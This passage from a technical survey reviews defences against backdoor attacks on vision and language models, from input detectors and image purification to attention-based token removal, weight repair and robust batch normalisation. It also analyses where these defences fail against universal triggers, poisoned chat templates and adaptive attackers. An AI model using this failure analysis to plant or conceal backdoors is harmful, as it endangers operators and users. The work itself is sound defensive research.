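| Various injected instructions and jailbreaks | 0.75–0.90 |
| Misleading tags, such as "#Sad" after a cheerful review | 0.75–0.81 |
| Harmful requests reworded to seem innocent | 0.67 |

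The detector works best when a short trigger controls the answer. In the last row, the harmful meaning is spread over the whole request, so no single mask removes it. Asking a language model whether to allow the prompt worked better in that case, with an AUROC of 0.81.

These figures exclude failed attacks, which Lin's group did not score. The most accurate thresholds ranged from about 4 for jailbreaks to about 7 for misleading tags, so a provider could not rely on one published number. Lin and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from the provider's own clean prompts, as with STRIP, but do not report the false-alarm rate this would give.

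### Which assumptions carry over

Most of these tests used backdoors planted in training. Whether the detectors would work against test-time backdoors depends on how the attacker set up the backdoor. Much of what follows is inferred from how the detectors work.

Universal image perturbations cause the most trouble. AnyDoor puts the same pattern on every image, and only the question determines whether the backdoor activates. A detector that examines only the image therefore has no way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Whatever its threshold $\tau$,

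$$\Pr\big[s(A(v)) > \tau \mid \text{trigger word}\big] = \Pr\big[s(A(v)) > \tau \mid \text{no trigger word}\big]$$

where $s$ is the suspicion score and $A(v)$ is the image with the pattern, provided the same kinds of images come with both kinds of question. This follows from the design of the attack and requires no experiment. If the defender set the threshold using images from before the attack, the detector may reject every image, including those with harmless questions. That would at least warn an operator that someone had tampered with the camera, but the service would stop working. If the defender used images that already had the pattern, the detector would probably accept nearly all of them.

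A detector that runs the image and question together has a better chance. Blending other pictures into the image while keeping the question could reveal an answer that does not change, as long as the pattern survives the blending. Trap on Text instead replaces the question, including the trigger word, so the model would no longer output the attacker's sentence and the request would look clean. In the closest test, Rong's group trained backdoors to require both a visual trigger and an unrelated word, such as "banana", in the question. Trap on Text reduced the ASR from 32% to 4.5% when the visual trigger covered a small part of the image, and from 22% to 0.7% when it altered the whole image. These reductions seem to contradict the argument, but the attacks were already weak without the defence, and the models may often have responded to the visual trigger alone. UniGuardian's masking seems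 better suited to AnyDoor, since hiding the trigger word should change the answer sharply, but Lin and colleagues tested it only on text.

UniGuardian has been tested directly on backdoors set up in the prompt. Lin's group gave models a rule to refuse any arithmetic question containing the letters "cf", and UniGuardian separated triggered from clean questions with an AUROC of 0.93 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.96 on a 70-billion-parameter one. They do not specify whether the clean questions also came with the rule. If the clean questions lacked it, the detector may have responded partly to the rule instead of the trigger. This matters for attacks that corrupt the developer's system prompt, which Hu and colleagues include in their survey, because every user's query then comes with the rule. The trigger was also conspicuous, and an older method based on finding improbable words did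 equally well on the smaller model.

For the altered chat template of Fogel and colleagues, the result should depend on whether the detector masks words before or after applying the template. If it masks the user's message and then applies the template to each version, hiding one word of the trigger phrase stops the template from adding the attacker's instruction, so the answer should change sharply. If it masks the finished prompt, the template has already added the instruction, so hiding the trigger phrase has no effect, and hiding four words of a long instruction may not disable it.

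Backdoors inserted into a running model's weights are the most similar to training-time backdoors, because a trigger in the input again produces a fixed answer. Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, found that such a backdoor also produced STRIP's low-entropy signal. An attacker who prepared for STRIP could remove the signal, though this lowered ASR from 99.97% to 95.16% and clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36%. Input detectors have one advantage over weight repair here, because triggers like ROBBIN's partly work even on correct weights, and a detector that responds to the model's behaviour might catch them whether or not the weights have been changed.

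The detector also assumes that the model stays the same during testing, which isn't true of a model that adapts to its inputs. In Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, the backdoor works only when the attacker's inputs are in the same batch as the triggered one. If the detector runs its altered copies in a separate batch, the backdoor is absent and the triggered image should look clean. If it adds the copies to the original batch, they change the mean and variance that all the inputs share, which might weaken the attack but would also change the answers other users get.

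## Cleaning inputs and repairing the model in use

A detector that rejects triggered inputs stops the attack but leaves the user without an answer. Other defences try to return the right answer by cleaning the image, blocking the trigger's effect inside the model, or changing the weights that respond to it. Nearly all the tests of these defences, like those of the detectors, used backdoors planted during training.

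### Replacing parts of an image

Blurring is the simplest way to damage a trigger, but blurring strongly enough to stop the attack can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In one test in *Mask and Restore* (2023), where the trigger was a single coloured pixel, weak blurring lowered the attack success rate only from 98.9% to 92.2%. Strong blurring lowered it to 10.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 75.5%. The paper's own method hides suspicious patches and restores them with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images.

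TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, published in September 2026, tries to replace only the regions that matter to the attack. It works as follows:

1. A segmentation model divides the image into regions. TRIM ignores very small regions, and also those above a size limit, which probably show the main object or the background.
2. For each remaining region, TRIM makes a copy of the image in which only that region is replaced. In small images it fills the gap from neighbouring pixels. In larger ones, an image generator paints in something plausible.
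3. The classifier labels every copy. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the copy without region $i$, TRIM flags the region when $f(\tilde{x}_i) \neq f(x)$.
4. TRIM merges the flagged regions, replaces them all at once in the original image, and returns the classifier's label for the result.

TRIM also stores a numerical description of each region it has tested, so it can skip the test when a similar region reappears. The defender needs only the model's labels, not clean examples or access to the weights. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report an ASR as low as 1.16% and clean accuracy as high as 87.87%. These are best-case results, and determining how much TRIM lowers clean accuracy requires a comparison with the same model without TRIM.

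The procedure seems likely to lose clean accuracy on images whose label depends on a small detail. In a photograph of a speed-limit sign, for example, the digits may form a separate region. Replacing them changes the label, so TRIM flags and erases them. If the digits are the only flagged region and the filling method gives the same result each time, the final label is the changed one from step 3. Every false flag of this kind turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The size limit protects large objects but not such details, and lowering it would let larger triggers through.

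Testing regions one at a time can also miss triggers when an image contains more than one, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy partly acknowledge. If one trigger dominates, removing the weaker one doesn't change the model's output, so TRIM does not flag it. Two equally strong copies of one trigger could be worse, because removing either leaves the other to activate the backdoor. TRIM might then store both as harmless and skip them in later images. The experiments did include images with multiple triggers, but an adaptive attacker would arrange them to exploit this weakness.

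### Cleaning the whole image

Masking works badly when a trigger is spread over the whole image, since there is no separate region to replace. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) instead clean the whole image by blurring it and then restoring it with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. Restoration alone tends to alter details, so they guide it with a description of the original image from a separate tagging model.

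In one example, a trigger made a classifier label a church as a dog, but the tagging model still produced tags such as "clock", "tower" and "church", and none related to dogs. Tags like these are enough for the diffusion model to draw a clock but not to show the original time, so the tagging model also supplies a more detailed numerical description. This description comes from the image before blurring, so it might carry some of the trigger back into the restored version. The defence also assumes that nobody has tampered with the tagging model.

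*ODPure* (2026), designed for object detectors, corrupts an image in several ways, restores each version with a diffusion model, and keeps the objects that the detector finds consistently across them. *BDFirewall* (2025) paints over visible triggers before dealing with fainter ones. The paper attributes some of the lost accuracy to errors in locating the trigger, which leave part of it in place and damage clean content elsewhere.

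A defender who knows the task can restrict cleaning to parts of the image that should not matter to it. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tried this on real robot arms that had learned to drop a screw when a common workshop object was in view. The defence marked the items needed for the task, used the robot's visual attention to find suspicious regions elsewhere, and removed those pixels. With the trigger present, the robot completed its sorting task in all five trials, compared with none after fine-tuning on clean data. The team also counts one successful attack among the five defended trials, but does not explain how both counts can be correct. A small onboard computer completed 29 task cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 32 without it. The defence would miss a trigger on the screw itself because it does not alter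 the task items.

### Blocking image tokens that take attention from the text

Cleaning the pixels has worked less well for models that answer questions about images. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on a LLaVA-1.5 model backdoored with a patch trigger. ZIP, which blurs and restores images, left the attack success rate (ASR) at 80.5%. An adapted version of the masked-autoencoder method left it at 88.3% and lowered the score on clean questions from 62.9 to 29.3.

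CleanSight, Zhang and colleagues' own defence, works on the model's attention. A vision-language model turns an image into several hundred tokens, each a list of numbers that mainly represents one patch of the image. When the model writes a word, each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that token. In the middle layers, the text of the question usually gets far more weight than the image. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger reverses this pattern by shifting attention from the question to the tokens around the trigger.

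For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, with attention weight $\alpha_j$ on token $j$, CleanSight computes the ratio

$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j \in \text{question}} \alpha_j^{\ell,h}}$$

It collects the ratios from all heads in three middle layers into a list $s$ and compares them with the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ from 200 clean examples:

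$$d = \left\lVert \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

If $d$ exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean scores, CleanSight flags the input. It then finds every image token that gets unusually high attention from any head and cuts that token's attention weight to almost zero in all later layers. Other inputs pass through unchanged.

The table shows some of the results, including the largest losses on clean data. OKVQA and VQAv2 contain questions about images, and both are scored by a form of accuracy. Flickr8k is a captioning dataset scored by CIDEr, which measures how much the model's captions overlap with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

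| Model and dataset | Attack | ASR, before → after | Clean score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 | BadNets | 100% → 0% | 62.9 → 62.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 | TrojVLM | 100% → 3.1% | 68.4 → 65.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, OKVQA | VLOOD | 100% → 0% | 66.5 → 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Flickr8k | VLOOD | 98.8% → 2.2% | 104.2 → 85.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, VQAv2 | Blended | 100% → 0% | 74.6 → 69.2 |
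| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQAv2 | BadNets | 100% → 0% | 86.3 → 85.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as almost identical. This holds for most of their tests, but the score for VLOOD on OKVQA fell by 13 points. In separate tests on VQAv2, at most 8% of clean inputs raised a false alarm. That rate could not explain a 13-point loss, even if the model had got every one of those inputs wrong. False alarms may be more common on OKVQA, or the scores may vary widely between runs.

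The team also tried three adaptive attacks, which retrain the backdoor with an added penalty. Two penalised abnormal attention ratios or deviation scores to evade detection, and the third spread attention evenly across the image to avoid token removal. CleanSight still detected at least 92% of triggered inputs, and the ASR after the defence was at most 7.4%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to redirect attention to work. The tests fit that argument, but the penalties barely hid the signal, so a better-designed penalty might weaken the defence more.

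### Removing tokens without an alarm

*PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also removes image tokens that attract too much attention, but does so for every input. For each layer, it averages the attention that each image token receives, sorts the tokens into clusters, and marks the cluster with the highest average. This marks too many tokens. Jiang and colleagues found that a trigger changes attention mostly in the deeper layers, so PurMM keeps a token marked only if that token or one next to it was marked in the deeper half of the network. It then sets the values of the tokens still marked to zero and has the model answer again.

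The trigger in the main tests was a small black square in the centre of the image, and the target was a refusal to answer.

| Model | Dataset | ASR, before → after | Clean score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ScienceQA | 99.6% → 0.8% | 87.3 → 84.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | IconQA | 84.4% → 4.0% | 82.3 → 80.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Flickr30k | 83.0% → 5.4% | 71.2 → 66.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | ScienceQA | 97.5% → 8.5% | 97.9 → 90.3 |
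| InternVL2.5-8B | IconQA | 93.1% → 31.5% | 97.2 → 93.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Flickr30k | 85.5% → 27.3% | 47.8 → 46.2 |

PurMM did much better on LLaVA than on the newer InternVL, where nearly a third of attacks on IconQA still succeeded. Jiang and colleagues also found that PurMM raised LLaVA's accuracy on triggered ScienceQA questions from 0.4% to 83.9%, almost the same as its accuracy on clean ones.

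Their adaptive attacker put two or three triggers in each image to spread out the model's attention. The attack success rate stayed below 4%, but clean accuracy fell to about 80%. This is a weaker test than CleanSight's, because the attacker did not train the backdoor to hide its effect on attention.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, later compared CleanSight and PurMM on the same LLaVA model and images. Both reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor to zero. Against TrojVLM, which inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal caption, the ASR was 11.7% with CleanSight and 50% with PurMM. Each answer took about 1.5 seconds without a defence, 2.2 with CleanSight and 4.7 with PurMM. Three of the researchers had also worked on CleanSight, so they had little reason to understate its performance.

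### Removing hijacked directions from the weights

Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, repairs the weights once, before the model goes into service. It targets the adapter, a small component that translates image features into a form the language model can use. A company often has someone else fine-tune the adapter for a particular task, which gives an attacker a chance to add a backdoor. The original adapter is public, so the defender can calculate what the fine-tuning changed:

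$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{original}}$$

Singular value decomposition breaks this change into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how strongly the change acts along each. Yang and colleagues compared backdoored adapters with clean ones fine-tuned for the same task. Most of the main directions were within 30 degrees of directions in the clean adapter, but a few were more than 70 degrees away. They call these "hijacked" because they serve the backdoor instead of the task.

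A defender has no clean adapter for comparison, so OrthoPurify makes a rough one by fine-tuning the original for eight steps on 64 clean examples. That is far too little to learn the task, but enough to find the main directions. OrthoPurify then collects every direction in the suspect adapter that is more than 50 degrees from the reference, as the columns of a matrix $D$, and removes them:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

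If an image feature $u$ lies entirely along the hijacked directions, then $DD^{\top}u = u$ and the repaired adapter gives $W_{\text{original}}\,u$, the output from before fine-tuning. If $u$ is perpendicular to those directions, then $DD^{\top}u = 0$ and the repaired adapter gives the same output as the fine-tuned one.

Yang and colleagues tested the repair against six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, using captioning and question answering. The attack success rate fell from between 82% and 100% to zero in all 24 combinations of attack, model and task. Clean scores mostly changed by a few points in either direction. The biggest gain was in the caption score for TrojVLM on LLaVA, which rose from 107.7 to 130.1, and the biggest loss was in the question score for VLOOD on LLaVA, which fell from 70.2 to 61.4. The repair takes about 50 seconds and adds nothing to the time per answer.

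An adaptive attacker who knew the reference directions and penalised any change to the adapter outside them beat the default setting. With a moderate penalty, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 91% even after the repair. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees brought the ASR back to zero, and a penalty strong enough to resist that setting destroyed the backdoor. But a defender cannot see the ASR and would have to choose the stricter threshold in advance. At 20 degrees the repair may also remove directions that belong to the task, and in these tests it lowered the caption score by as much as 8.5 points.

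### Choosing neurons to prune with Shapley values

OrthoPurify needs clean examples and the original weights. *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2024 conference version) describes how to repair an image classifier without either, using a batch of about 100 unlabelled images that arrive while the model is in service. Around 10 of these images carry the trigger.

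The first stage looks for triggered images. For each image, the method temporarily prunes the neurons that respond strongly to it, except those that matter most to the batch as a whole, and counts how many of the batch's predictions change. A triggered image activates the backdoor's neurons, so pruning them also changes the predictions for other triggered images. The method keeps the six images with the highest counts.

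The second stage decides which neurons to remove for good, using Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are neurons. Let $V(S)$ be the model's performance when only the neurons in the set $S$ are working. Remove the neurons one by one in a random order $\pi$, and let $S_\pi^i$ be the ones that remain after neuron $i$ has gone. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is the average loss caused by removing it, over all possible orders:

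$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[V\big(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}\big) - V\big(S_\pi^i\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a backdoor works as long as either of two neurons is present. Removing just one has no effect, so a one-at-a-time test like TRIM's would give both a score of zero. If neurons are removed in a random order, the backdoor stops working when the second of the pair is removed. Each neuron has an even chance of being second, so each gets a Shapley value of ½.

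Computing every order is impossible for thousands of neurons, so Guan and colleagues average over 40 random orders and stop each one once performance collapses. They calculate two values per neuron. The first uses the ASR on the six suspicious images, taking the model's own predictions as the attacker's target. The second uses accuracy on the whole batch, again with the model's predictions as labels, and averages the sizes of the changes so that gains and losses do not cancel out. They prune neurons that score high on the first value and low on the second.

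| Network and dataset | ASR, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.2% → 2.3% | 92.3% → 89.7% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 85.4% → 2.6% | 89.9% → 87.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 99.0% → 2.1% | 54.3% → 50.1% |

These are averages over six or seven attacks. The largest single drop in accuracy was 10 points, on Tiny-ImageNet, against an attack that uses a different trigger for every image. Guan and colleagues suggest that networks trained on this harder dataset have fewer spare neurons, and that fine-tuning on clean data could restore the accuracy.

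Both stages matter. When the team pruned neurons by how strongly they responded to the suspicious images, instead of by Shapley value, the average ASR on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 was 16.4%. When they kept the Shapley values but picked the images at random, the ASR was 65.2% and clean accuracy fell by 8.6 points. Similar problems might arise if a batch contained no triggered images, because the method would still select six and use them to decide what to prune. For sparse attacks, in which only 1% of images carry the trigger, the team pooled 20 batches and used two detectors. This reduced the ASR to 5.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 7.8 points.

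The repair also cannot start until an attack occurs, because the defence learns about the backdoor from triggered inputs. Unless the service delays its answers, the attacks that supply those inputs will succeed before the model is repaired. Guan and colleagues did not test an attacker who designed the backdoor to disrupt the pruning.

### Why some defences cost little on clean data

An alarm limits the damage that cleaning does to clean inputs. If the alarm wrongly fires on a share $q$ of clean inputs, and cleaning costs $g$ points of accuracy on average, then

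$$\text{loss of clean accuracy} \approx q \times g$$

provided the wrongly flagged inputs are typical. CleanSight's results allow a rough check. For the BadNets backdoor on VQAv2, removing high-attention tokens from every input lowered the clean score by 10.4 points, from 62.9 to 52.5. With a false-alarm rate of 4%, the formula predicts a loss of 0.4 points, and the measured loss was 0.3. The price of an alarm is that a trigger it misses gets no treatment at all.

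A defence without an alarm has to make $g$ small by removing only what the trigger uses. Yang and colleagues tested this on an adapter with a BadNets backdoor by removing three directions, chosen in different ways. Removing three hijacked directions took out 3.4% of the fine-tuning, measured by its squared size. The ASR fell from 99.4% to zero, and the caption score rose from 121.5 to 125.9. Removing the three directions most like those of a clean adapter took out more of the fine-tuning, 15.4%, but was less effective, leaving the ASR at 83.8% and lowering the caption score to 112.7.

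This kind of precision depends on the trigger and the task using different parts of the model. When they share neurons, as they probably did in the repair that lowered accuracy on one CIFAR-100 class by 52 points, no choice of neurons removes the backdoor without also reducing accuracy on clean data.

### When the weights hold no backdoor

The methods make different assumptions about what there is to clean or repair.

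| Method | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| TRIM | A trigger in a limited part of the image |
| SemPurify | A trigger in the image that blurring destroys |
| CleanSight, PurMM | A trigger in the image that attracts unusual attention |
| OrthoPurify | A backdoor in the fine-tuned weights, and a trustworthy original |
| Test-Time Backdoor Defense (Guan and colleagues) | Neurons that serve the backdoor more than the task, and triggered images in the batch |

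The last two have nothing to repair when the attack is AnyDoor's pattern on a camera, but they might still change the model. When Yang and colleagues ran OrthoPurify on four adapters with no backdoor, it found directions to remove every time. Three scores rose slightly or moderately, but LLaVA's score on VQAv2 fell from 71.0 to 66.9. Pruning would also be risky, because the pattern works through ordinary neurons that the model needs for other images.

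Cleaning the image requires no assumption about the weights, which is why JPEG compression could work against AnyDoor. It could also help against triggers that, like ROBBIN's, partly work even when the weights are correct. TRIM is less suited to AnyDoor's whole-image noise, which isn't confined to one region, or to a frame around the edge, which a segmentation model may not separate from the scene.

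CleanSight and PurMM are harder to judge because both rely on an attention pattern seen in models that attackers had fine-tuned. If AnyDoor's image pattern also draws attention away from the question, removing the affected tokens might disable it. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into a 24 by 24 grid, so a 6-pixel frame lies within the outermost 92 of its 576 patches, which often contain little important content. But the image encoder mixes information between patches, so part of the frame's effect could survive their removal. Neither defence removes words from the question, so AnyDoor's trigger word would also remain.

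Pruning could in principle help against flipped bits, but it might remove a feature the network needs, whereas reloading the correct weights does not reduce accuracy. The attack on adaptation needs a different remedy, such as more robust batch statistics.

If an attacker poisons the prompt or chat template, the image and the weights may both be clean, and none of these methods would remove the attacker's instruction from the prompt.

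## Defending adaptation without losing its benefit

Test-time adaptation helps because the model changes in response to its inputs, but attackers can exploit this. Freezing the model would completely prevent attacks that rely on adaptation, but it would also remove the accuracy gains on foggy, grainy or otherwise unfamiliar data.

One channel of one layer is enough to show the conflict. Suppose fog shifts the channel's mean by $s$, and the attacker's inputs shift the batch's mean by a further $d$. The service estimates the mean by mixing the value saved from training, with weight $\alpha$, and the value from the batch, with weight $1-\alpha$. Its estimate then misses the true mean of the foggy images by

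$$(1-\alpha)\,d - \alpha s$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, the attacker has no effect but the fog goes uncorrected, and when it is 0, the model corrects for the fog but the attacker's shift has its full effect. Values in between reduce one error but increase the other. To do better, a defence needs some way to tell the two shifts apart.

### Two reference points

The adaptation gain is the accuracy of the adapted model on shifted data minus that of the same model left unchanged. In terms of error rates,

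$$G = E_{\text{frozen}} - E_{\text{adapted}}$$

A model that adapts at test time without a defence gets the full benefit of adaptation but is fully exposed to attacks through it, while a frozen model has neither the benefit nor the exposure. A useful defence keeps most of the benefit when there is no attack and still performs better than the frozen model when there is one.

Su and colleagues measured the error rates of frozen and adapted models on the same data, at the highest level of corruption. On CIFAR-10-C, the frozen model got 43.8% of images wrong and TENT got 19.7% wrong, a gain of 24.1 percentage points. The table gives this gain for five adaptation methods, first without an attack and then under the most damaging of the tested attacks. A negative number means that the frozen model made fewer errors than the adapted one.

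| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 24.1 / −30.1 | −14.0 / −45.9 | 18.6 / 4.1 |
| EATA | 25.8 / −1.4 | 14.0 / −1.1 | Not tested |
| SAR | 24.9 / 17.0 | 14.6 / −9.9 | 20.8 / 9.5 |
| CoTTA | 27.4 / 25.5 | 14.1 / 13.4 | 19.1 / 13.3 |
| ROID | 27.4 / 24.7 | 17.1 / 14.0 | 28.7 / 22.2 |

EATA and SAR ignore inputs for which the model's predictions are uncertain. CoTTA averages the model's weights over time, and ROID keeps mixing the adapted weights with the original ones. CoTTA and ROID kept most of their gain from adaptation under every attack, whereas TENT often ended up far worse than a frozen model. TENT did badly on CIFAR-100-C even without an attacker, probably because errors built up as the model kept adapting to changing types of corruption.

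These attacks only lower accuracy and have no trigger. The poisoned inputs also arrived in separate batches, between the ordinary ones, so they could do harm only through lasting changes to the model. The attacks therefore don't test defences against a backdoor that works through the mean and variance of a single batch containing both poisoned and ordinary inputs.

### Centring on the median

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, protect the shared statistics by replacing the mean with the median. For the values $h_1, \dots, h_m$ in one channel, MedBN computes

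$$\eta = \operatorname{median}(h_1, \dots, h_m), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(h_k-\eta)^2$$

and uses $\eta$ and $\rho^2$ in place of the usual mean and variance. It needs no retraining and fits any adaptation method that uses batch normalisation. Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, while the median stays within the range of the clean values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious.

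The proof covers the centre but not the scale. This gap matters when, for example, an attacker adds ten values of 20 to 190 clean values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| | No attack | Mean | Median (MedBN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Scale | 1 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| A clean value of 0 becomes | 0 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| A clean value of 2 becomes | 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

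The median hardly moves, but the scale rises to about 4.5 whether deviations are measured from the mean or the median, because both versions square them and the square of 20 is 400. MedBN therefore keeps the clean values centred but still squeezes them together.

Park and colleagues tested DIA's main version, which targets one chosen input. Correcting the centre alone stopped most of these attacks. The table shows the results for TENT.

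| Dataset | Malicious share of batch | ASR, ordinary → MedBN | Error without attack, ordinary → MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 72.4% → 18.4% | 13.7% → 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 79.3% → 4.2% | 37.7% → 39.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 91.5% → 0.4% | 61.1% → 68.4% |

MedBN also worked on a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. With one malicious image in a batch of three, it cut the ASR from 69.2% to zero, while a standard measure of labelling quality fell from 25.4% to 24.2%.

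Park and colleagues' description of the performance loss as negligible is fair for CIFAR-10-C but not for ImageNet-C, where the error rose by 7.3 points. A model that recomputed its mean and variance without TENT's parameter update had an error of 66.6% on ImageNet-C, so MedBN removed the update's entire benefit. The paper gives no error for a frozen model. If the 82.1% that Su and colleagues found for the same type of network applies, MedBN lost about a third of the 21-point gain from adaptation.

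Whether that price is worth paying depends partly on how common attacks are. When DIA tried to lower overall accuracy on ImageNet-C, TENT's error in an attacked batch was 72.8% with ordinary normalisation and 68.0% with MedBN. If an attacker poisons a share $q$ of the batches, MedBN has the lower average error when

$$68.4(1-q) + 68.0\,q < 61.1(1-q) + 72.8\,q$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 60%. On CIFAR-10-C, where MedBN costs much less, the same calculation gives about 5%. Average error is the wrong measure for a targeted attack, though. An operator might accept thousands of extra ordinary mistakes to prevent one misread stop sign.

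### A scale based on the median

The squared deviations can also be replaced with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. In the example above, it would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.72. Park and colleagues tried this substitution on models that recompute their statistics but keep their other parameters fixed.

| Centre and scale | CIFAR-10-C, error without attack / ASR | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
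|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, squared deviations | 14.9% / 83.9% | 40.1% / 91.8% | 66.6% / 97.8% |
| Median, squared deviations (MedBN) | 15.2% / 19.2% | 40.8% / 2.8% | 69.6% / 0.4% |
| Median, median deviation | 18.4% / 2.9% | 46.1% / 0.1% | 85.1% / 0.3% |

The last version gave the best protection on every dataset but was much less accurate. Its error on ImageNet-C was higher than the 82.1% that Su and colleagues measured for a frozen model, so an operator might do better to turn adaptation off.

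Part of this accuracy loss may come from a mismatch in scale. For values on a bell curve, the median deviation is only about two thirds of the standard deviation, so dividing by it makes every value about one and a half times as large as those the network was trained on. The published formula doesn't correct for this. Multiplying the deviation by a constant would fix it for bell-shaped values, but real channels are often lopsided, so a correction might recover only some of the accuracy.

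### MedBN against the triggered attack

The attacker in those tests knew about MedBN, but the tests may still have overestimated its robustness. Attackers find malicious images by following gradients, and a median provides little gradient because a small change to any value except the middle one leaves the median unchanged.

Park and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which added a penalty to keep the median of the malicious inputs close to that of the clean ones. It succeeded 7.5% of the time against MedBN with TENT on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 18.4% for the non-adaptive attack. But its success against ordinary normalisation also fell, from 72.4% to 31.9%. The penalty seems mainly to have weakened the attack, so this result is poor evidence that MedBN withstands an adaptive attacker.

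Nguyen and Nguyen avoided the gradient problem with their sample-wise attack, which changes only the answers to inputs with a trigger. They computed the perturbations on the original model with ordinary batch normalisation, then sent the images to a service that used MedBN. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, ranging from 71.9% to 84.4% depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Without the defence, the range was 79.3% to 95.9%.

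This does not contradict the proof, because the attacker supplied half of every batch and the proof assumes a smaller share. The perturbations were also faint. A median protects against a few extreme values, but many moderate ones can move it. If 100 of 200 values shift by half a standard deviation, the mean and the median both move by a quarter of a standard deviation.

MedBN might do much better when malicious images make up a smaller share of the batch. Against DIA on CIFAR-10-C, a model that only recomputed its statistics with MedBN had an ASR of 7.1% when 10 of 200 images were malicious and 38.3% when 80 were. Nguyen and Nguyen did not report how their attack fared against MedBN at lower shares.

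### Filtering out uncertain inputs

Entropy filters, such as those in EATA and SAR, exclude an input from the parameter update if the model's prediction for it is too uncertain. They don't reduce accuracy, and often improve it, because the model learns poorly from uncertain predictions. In the tests by Park and colleagues, a version of EATA had a lower error than TENT on all three datasets (59.1% versus 61.1% on ImageNet-C).

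Filters work against attackers who send images that make the model uncertain. When Su and colleagues poisoned the data with such images, a filter cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 73.9% to 35.9%. They then designed a second attack whose images made the model confidently wrong. Against this attack, the filter lowered the error only from 54.1% to 46.2%, which is still worse than freezing the model.

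Nguyen and Nguyen's attack images also pass the filter, because the model's predictions have even lower entropy on them than on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time against EATA and 95.9% against SAR, slightly more often than against TENT, which has no filter. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the low entropy to the optimisation, which reduces uncertainty to make the target label more likely.

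A more basic problem with filtering is that the service can measure an input's entropy only after running the batch through the model, when the attacker's inputs have already influenced the shared mean and variance. Leaving those inputs out of the parameter update does not undo their influence. Even a perfect filter would protect the current batch only if the service removed the flagged inputs and ran the others again.

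Rejecting unusually confident inputs as well would not help much, because this would also reject many ordinary images that the model gets right. In Park and colleagues' experiments, malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained.

### Averaging the statistics over time

A service can also limit how much influence any one batch has. One way is to keep a running average of the mean,

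$$\hat\mu_t = \alpha\,\hat\mu_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\mu_t$$

and do the same for the variance, starting from the values saved in training. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the setting that Park and colleagues used, a batch that would have moved the mean by 1.0 moves it by only 0.2. The protection weakens if the attacker keeps going. After $k$ similar batches the shift is $1 - 0.8^k$, or about 0.67 after five.

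For models that adapt only their statistics, the running average reduced DIA's success from 83.9% to 18.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 97.8% to 11.0% on ImageNet-C. Error without an attack stayed at 14.9% on the first dataset and rose by 1.7 points on the second. DIA did about as well when the attacker poisoned every batch instead of one. However, DIA targeted a new input each time, so its shifts may have partly cancelled out. A backdoor pushes towards the same label in every batch, so its effect could build up in line with the formula.

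SoTTA, an adaptation method that combines a running average with a confidence filter, blocked most attacks on ImageNet-C without raising error above TENT's. DIA succeeded 15.3% of the time against SoTTA and 91.5% against TENT, and SoTTA's error without an attack was 60.9%, slightly lower than TENT's. On CIFAR-100-C, SoTTA cut the attack success rate from 79.3% to 7.6%, but its error was 3.5 points higher than TENT's.

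### Averaging the weights

The same idea applies to the weights. CoTTA keeps two copies of the model. One copy, the student, learns from each batch. The other, the teacher, supplies the predictions from which the student learns, and its weights are a slow average of the student's:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta + 0.001\,\theta$$

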